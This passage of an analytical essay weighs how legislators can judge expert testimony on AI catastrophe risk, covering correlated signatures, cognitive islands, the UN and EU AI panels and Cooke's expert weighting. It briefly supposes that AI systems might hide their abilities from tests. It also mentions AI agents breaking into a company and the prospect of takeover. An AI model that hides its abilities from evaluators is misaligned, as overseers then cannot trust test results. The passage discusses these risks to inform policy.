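| The same safety researcher gives a reassurance | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| Employee gives up valuable shares to issue a warning | 12% | 2% | 6 | 24% |

The safety researcher's warning is weak evidence because she would probably have given it even if the risk were low. Her reassurance would be strong evidence for the same reason. People often ignore everything a biased speaker says, when they should discount only the statements that the bias favours. The employee's warning shows that a statement can be strong evidence even if few people would make it whether it were true or false, because only the ratio of those two probabilities matters.

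To choose these numbers, a listener has to know whether the speaker stands to gain or lose from the statement, and with company heads this is often unclear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and Kennedy remarks that Anthropic's new investors cannot complain that Amodei kept quiet. Such a warning might frighten away customers and bring in regulators, but it might also advertise how powerful the product is, or lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A warning in a share prospectus should get a ratio close to 1, because lawyers tell companies to disclose almost any risk that investors could later sue over.

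Listeners should also check whether someone who seems to be speaking against their own interest really is. Michael Jordan told Cerf that young employees who resign with a warning claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options, and that resigning makes them feel virtuous and important. A reporter could check Jordan's claim about money by asking what Jacob Coxon gave up.

In lectures he gave just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% and said that AI laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A statement that you fully expected should hardly change your mind, even when it looks like a statement against interest. Christiano's looks like one because stopping would hurt OpenAI, but he was describing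 how AI might take over long before he joined the board, and anyone who knew that would have expected another warning. Hinton's warning in November likewise adds little to the one he gave in September.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past successes may be the best evidence a novice can get. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street will know. A person who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something the rest of us don't.

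Forecasting records do not yet show who is right about an AI catastrophe, and another year without one would only slightly favour the people who are not worried. Levy uses car repair to illustrate a further difficulty. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if AI companies take expensive precautions and no disaster follows, some people will say the precautions worked and others that there was never any danger.

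### How much a hundred signatures are worth

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of signatures can naturally seem like far better evidence than ten.

Goldman explains why another expert's signature on a letter may not add evidence. Suppose a student sees that her supervisor has signed a letter. If she signs too, her signature adds evidence only if she is more likely to follow him when the letter is right than when it is wrong. If she follows him 80% of the time in either case, her signature adds nothing, even though she sometimes refuses. She can learn all his arguments from him and still add evidence, as long as she looks for objections and would not sign if she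 found a good one.

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If *n* experts each estimate a quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the average correlation between those errors is *r*, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When experts' errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and averaging *n* estimates divides the variance (a measure of the typical squared error) by *n*. Any error the experts share remains in the average, so if the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single estimate. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise.

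If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3 (an invented figure), ten experts would count for about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred would count for 100/30.7, or about three. The ninety people who sign after the first ten would therefore add less than one independent expert. No number of experts could count for more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The two calculations can be roughly combined, although a signature is not a numerical estimate. If each independent warning doubles the odds, three of them raise a 5% probability to about 30%. Treating just ten signatures as independent warnings would raise it to more than 98%.

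Another weakness of open letters is that readers see who signed but not who declined. A hundred signatures mean much more if the organisers asked 120 people than if they asked 20,000. The signatories may also have entered the field because they already held the letter's view. All this applies equally to reassuring letters. A reader can learn more from finding two or three signatories who relied on different evidence, such as a security engineer who has studied the logs of a break-in and a historian who has studied how governments respond to new weapons.

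In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it is not independent of others. In at least some cases, a follower's opinion seems to add evidence. For instance, if a student is good at choosing supervisors, her decision to follow a particular supervisor is evidence that he is reliable.

Levy argues that scientists have to depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. Only someone who knows the field well can tell when this dependence is excessive, so critics can easily accuse a field of groupthink, and novices will struggle to judge whether they are right. LeCun has called the effective altruism movement "super toxic", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. If he means that its members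 copy their views on AI from one another, he is claiming that *r* is high, and he would need evidence about how they formed those views.

A novice cannot measure *r*, the correlation between the signatories' opinions, but she can try several values. A hundred signatures count for only about nine independent opinions if *r* is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5.

### Levy's objection and Anderson's reply

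Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and that the criteria can be useful, but he objects that we can use them only to extend trust we already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the scientists they employ, while someone who thinks those universities are corrupt may check credentials just as carefully but look for ones from institutions they do trust. The criteria therefore help least when a person has no idea whom to trust or already trusts the wrong people. Levy says that to do better, a novice would have to judge things like whether a field's members are too dependent on one another, which takes expertise she lacks.

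This is a serious problem for the AI dispute, because two senators can apply the criteria correctly and still disagree about Coxon. One who trusts AI companies may see Coxon's three years inside them as a qualification, while one who distrusts them may see the same years as a source of bias.

Anderson is more optimistic, arguing that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge who is trustworthy. She tests this on climate change. The first results of a simple search lead to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. Levy could reply that this works only for people who already trust scientific journals. Anderson's method does not help the senator choose a side on AI, because there is no consensus.

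A senator who suspends judgement, as Anderson recommends in such cases, still has to vote on the bill to ban superintelligence. She can ask whether the bill would do more good than harm if the probability of the danger were 5%, and then ask the same question for 24%. If the answer is the same for both, she can vote without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

Anderson's criteria are also better for spotting bad testimony than for identifying the best expert. She tells laypeople to be suspicious of anyone who quotes out of context, misrepresents opponents or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. A senator's staff can often check for these faults by reading both sides. Levy would rightly say that a skilled deceiver will avoid such obvious faults. Failing these checks is therefore a good reason to trust a speaker somewhat less, though passing them should add little trust.

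### Cognitive islands

Novices can choose an expert more easily in some fields than in others. Someone who knows nothing about engineering can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no test that most of us could understand, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and we can see that reactors work. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" if novices have no test for expertise in it and it is not connected to another field that has one. Only an expert can recognise the experts in such a field. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and art.

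Anyone can see that chatbots work, so machine learning is not a cognitive island, a field in which only experts can recognize other experts. We trust particle physicists because of reactors, which would not work if the physics were badly wrong. But chatbots don't give us the same reason to trust the people who built them about the danger. They work just as well whether Hinton or LeCun is right about superintelligence, so their success is no evidence about which of them to believe.

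Some questions about risk have outside tests. A layperson can understand that a group of AI agents broke into a company, and can check whether someone had predicted it. Whether people would keep control of a superintelligence is much closer to being an island, a question with no such tests. It may be better described as what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a field whose tests and connections exist but are hard for outsiders to use. Nguyen's example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Experiments on current models bear on control, but it takes some expertise to say how much.

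People on a cognitive island can still find some evidence of who the experts are if they already know a little. Nguyen argues that if an adviser keeps raising arguments that you had not thought of and come to accept as better than your own, you have a reason to think the adviser knows more than you do. But you are using your own judgement to recognise the better arguments. If your judgement is badly wrong, you will choose advisers who share its faults, and they will make you more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

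A congressional aide who already worries about AI might find that Bengio explains her worry better than she could, and ask him whom to read next. An aide who doubts the danger might do the same with LeCun. After a year, both would know far more about AI and disagree more than when they started. Each could reduce the risk of drifting further apart by asking their adviser for a prediction about existing systems that the other adviser would reject, then waiting for the result. Both aides would then have evidence they hadn't selected to fit their own views.

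## Selecting and weighting an expert panel

An institution that has promised a panel of experts has to name them, even when experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required him to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

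### Who sits on the UN panel

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to its FAQ. The members had to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa has contributory expertise in how false information spreads, but not in how to control an AI system. That may not matter much, because a chair has to notice when a summary is unfair to one side, as a good editor does.

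Choosing members by region improves a panel's knowledge of some questions more than others. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave the example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". A doctor who speaks Tigrinya would catch this error, which a far more famous computer scientist in California would miss. Nationality is a much weaker guide to who can judge whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. On that question, having members from many countries mainly gives governments a reason to accept the panel's answer.

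Judging by the short biographies on the page *Panel Members*, about three quarters of the 40 members work mainly in computer science or AI. The others include a philosopher, a physician and a former chief economist of an investment fund. None of the biographies describes a historian, a political scientist or an accident investigator. The panel is therefore well equipped to assess Carlsmith's first premise, on whether powerful systems are feasible, but poorly equipped to assess the fifth, which depends on how states handle a disaster. The General Assembly also barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, which affect the incentives to build such systems and the response if one goes wrong.

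The United States opposed the panel and asked for a recorded vote, which it lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That objection is about who should assess AI, so it would apply to any 40 people. Ukraine, which abstained, objected to the Russian nominee because of his senior post at a state-owned bank. Britain voiced support but urged the members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules.

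### What the panel reported

The UN's AI panel published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. Oweke adds that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel and left its members to write their own.

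The panel mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence it may be too late to act. The members described the text as a broad consensus and said that none of them was expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this how many members doubted a particular sentence.

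Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this complaint a week later in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The General Assembly had told the panel to guard its independence, but its report included no declarations of members' interests and no account of how members settled disputes. They also noticed that the panel criticised companies for testing their own systems while relying heavily on evidence from those companies. They stressed that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported on links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.

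The panel's second publication, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The members gave no probability for a severe loss of control. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, they added that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI would stay controllable. The brief acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible and others consider it highly unlikely. This is accurate, but a legislator would learn more from knowing which step in the argument the two groups disagree about.

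In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the UN's AI panel had described the wrong problem. The panel saw agents with goals of their own, but they saw a company that had neglected ordinary security, which calls for liability law. The two descriptions are compatible, since a court could hold a company liable for an agent that pursued the wrong goal. But a panel made up mostly of computer scientists is likely to choose the technical description.

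### The European panel

The European Union's scientific panel has the narrower job of helping to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The selection rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) call for up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise. The last of these covers people who study how AI affects society.

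| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Nationality | No more than two members from any country | One to three from each participating European country, if enough qualified people apply |
| Ties to AI companies | Members must disclose them | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect a member's independence |
| Declarations of interest | Members must make them | Members must make them, and the Commission must publish them |
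| Evidence held by companies | No power to demand it | Members can ask the Commission to demand it |

By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European rules would probably exclude all four. The rules would not automatically exclude someone who left an AI company a week before joining, but that person would have to declare any shares they had kept.

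A member of the EU panel who is in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people, to request information from a company. The Commission's AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only that member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see what the company sends. Issuing a formal alert about a dangerous model requires a majority of the whole panel, so at least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for it may have to rely on three colleagues' account of the information.

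### Access and independence

Outsiders with the skills to judge an AI company's safety tests usually cannot see the results. Adding employees, who can see them, does not solve the problem, because their salaries and shares give them a stake in the company and their duty of confidentiality means they can seldom tell the other panel members what they know. The four employees on the UN panel make it somewhat less independent, but none works at OpenAI or Anthropic, so none could have seen the July incident from inside.

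Companies have begun to give independent evaluators inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The finding bears directly on Kokotajlo's warning about automated AI research, and an outsider could hardly have measured the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could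 help other developers move faster.

That may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that METR studies. But other experts still cannot check the estimate, so they can only decide how far to trust METR. In METR's favour, it also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a conclusion that an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to reach.

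In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope could matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where text was redacted but not which questions the assessors had no permission to ask.

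A panel that relies on these evaluators should track which evaluator supplied each finding. METR has examined Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's assessors, and investigated the Hugging Face incident for a report that the UN panel used. If Anthropic, OpenAI and the UN panel all report the same finding, METR may be the source each time.

Two steps can restore some of what readers lose through redaction. A second team, chosen by the panel rather than the company, could read the full text and state publicly whether the conclusion follows. The evaluator could also say what it would have concluded from the published evidence alone. If METR would have estimated a doubling either way, the redacted text matters less.

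### Cooke's method

Once the panel is chosen, somebody has to decide whether its members' estimates count equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method of weighting experts by testing them, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Risk analysts have since used it for subjects including volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

Each expert first answers test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert can expect about one true answer to fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle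 and high figures, and one above the high figure.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. The analyst measures the miss with

D = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E)

where O is the number of answers that fell in each of the four places and E is the number expected there. For an expert whose counts were 2, 7, 9 and 2, D is about 2.03. Statistical tables (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) show that a calibrated expert would do this badly about 57% of the time, so the score is 0.57.

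An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The second score therefore rewards narrow ranges. It is

I = Σ p ln(p/r)

where p is the probability that the expert put in each of the four places (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and r is the share of all plausible values that lies there. The analyst averages this over the questions. The weight is proportional to calibration times information, and anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, here 0.05, gets no weight.

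| Expert | Where the 20 answers fell | Calibration | Share of plausible values inside the range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 33% |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 30% | 0.79 | 0.45 | 67% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0% |

Half of the true answers fell outside C's 90% ranges, even though C sounds the most precise. B is a little less well calibrated than A but gets twice the weight because B's ranges are half as wide. Suppose the experts then estimate the probability that a new model will pass a test for a dangerous capability, and A says 20%, B says 10% and C says 60%. The simple average is 30%, while the average using Cooke's weights is about 13%.

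Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked the method on 33 studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest. It beat the equally weighted combination in 26 studies. This is good evidence for questions that resemble the test questions, but such a check cannot cover other kinds.

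For advanced AI, the questions used to test experts would have to be about existing systems, such as the score a model will get on a benchmark next month. Good answers show that an expert follows the field and knows the limits of their own knowledge. They may not show who is right about a superintelligence, and people's short-range accuracy has so far had almost no relation to their long-range views. C might predict benchmarks badly and still be the only one of the three who understands how a system could hide its abilities from a test. If systems do begin to hide their abilities, experts who take test results at face value will score well on these questions until doing so becomes dangerous.

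A panel could use Cooke's weights for questions about the next year or two and publish the equally weighted answer alongside the weighted one. For questions about the more distant future, the weights would make the answer look more scientific without giving anyone more reason to believe it.

### Experts in court

Satta argues that expert witnesses in court must not testify on matters outside their own field. On Satta's account, judges should exclude witnesses who are recognisably outside their field, lawyers should expose them in cross-examination, and jurors should give their testimony less weight. Satta thinks courts can often recognise such witnesses from their credentials and track record. Credentials and track records are not much help, though, in deciding who is an expert on a technology that does not exist yet.

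A court nearly faced this problem in March 2008, when two men asked a federal judge in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator nearing completion at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They feared it would create tiny black holes, one of which might swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case without ruling on the danger, because the American contribution to the project did not give the court authority over it.

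In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson asks what a judge should have done if the case had gone ahead. He points out that few people other than particle physicists could follow the physics, and that these physicists had a stake in the collider, since many worked at CERN or were waiting for its data. Their reassurances had also changed. Physicists had thought that no collider could come close to making black holes, until some calculated in 2001 that this one might. CERN's 2003 safety review then relied on a theory that such black holes would evaporate at once, which nobody had observed. A further review in 2008 added that cosmic rays hit dense stars at least as hard as the collider's particles hit each other, and that those stars have survived.

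Johnson thinks a judge who cannot assess the physics can still examine how the safety assurances were produced, including who wrote the reviews, what they stood to lose and how often the reasoning had to be revised. This is useful, but it can mislead, because people may replace one argument with another either to defend a conclusion they want or because they are checking their work. The argument from the stars was also the best of the three, because it relied on something astronomers could see.

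Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. People who are not physicists can help estimate how often such arguments fail, for instance by counting how many published papers were later withdrawn.

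CERN's physicists had a stake in the outcome, but they published their arguments, so any physicist could look for mistakes. In AI, the people with a stake also hold much of the evidence, so outsiders are less able to check their claims.

### Choices for a panel's designer

If the Senate wanted a panel of twelve to advise it on the bill to ban superintelligence, it could start from the questions the panel must answer, as Carlsmith did. It could give three seats to people who train or test advanced models and two to security researchers. Two people who study how companies behave could judge whether a firm would release an unsafe system, and two who study how governments handle crises could judge the response. The last three seats could go to a liability lawyer, a moral philosopher and someone with a good forecasting record. Current employees of AI companies would be better as witnesses than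 as members, because the panel could then question them and ask for documents without giving them a vote on the conclusions.

A panel should include dissenters on questions that the evidence has not settled. The evidence has settled that HIV causes AIDS, so a panel on the treatment of AIDS should not include someone who denies it for the sake of balance. Nothing comparable has settled whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, so a panel on which everybody agreed with Bengio, or with LeCun, would be badly chosen. Each camp could nominate some of the members, all of whom would have to pass the same tests of expertise. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set out competing views and the basis for each. A minority should also be able to write its own account, since the majority may not describe the minority's reasons well, and the minority should say what result would change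 its mind.

Panel members could answer only the questions for which they have the evidence and skills, and leave the others blank. This is Satta's rule for witnesses, applied to a panel. Readers would then see how few people were prepared to answer some questions. Members should also be free to answer that nobody knows.

The panel should then publish the spread of answers to each question. If nine members put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and three put it at 40%, the average is about 11%, which none of them believes, and the median is 1%, which doesn't reflect the three higher estimates. The panel need not name its members, who may be more candid if anonymous, but it should list each estimate with the member's field and whether it depends on confidential evidence. A senator who learned that only the three had tested the models would have reason to ask what they had seen. If the three came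 from several fields, it would be better to ask which premise they and the other members disagreed about.
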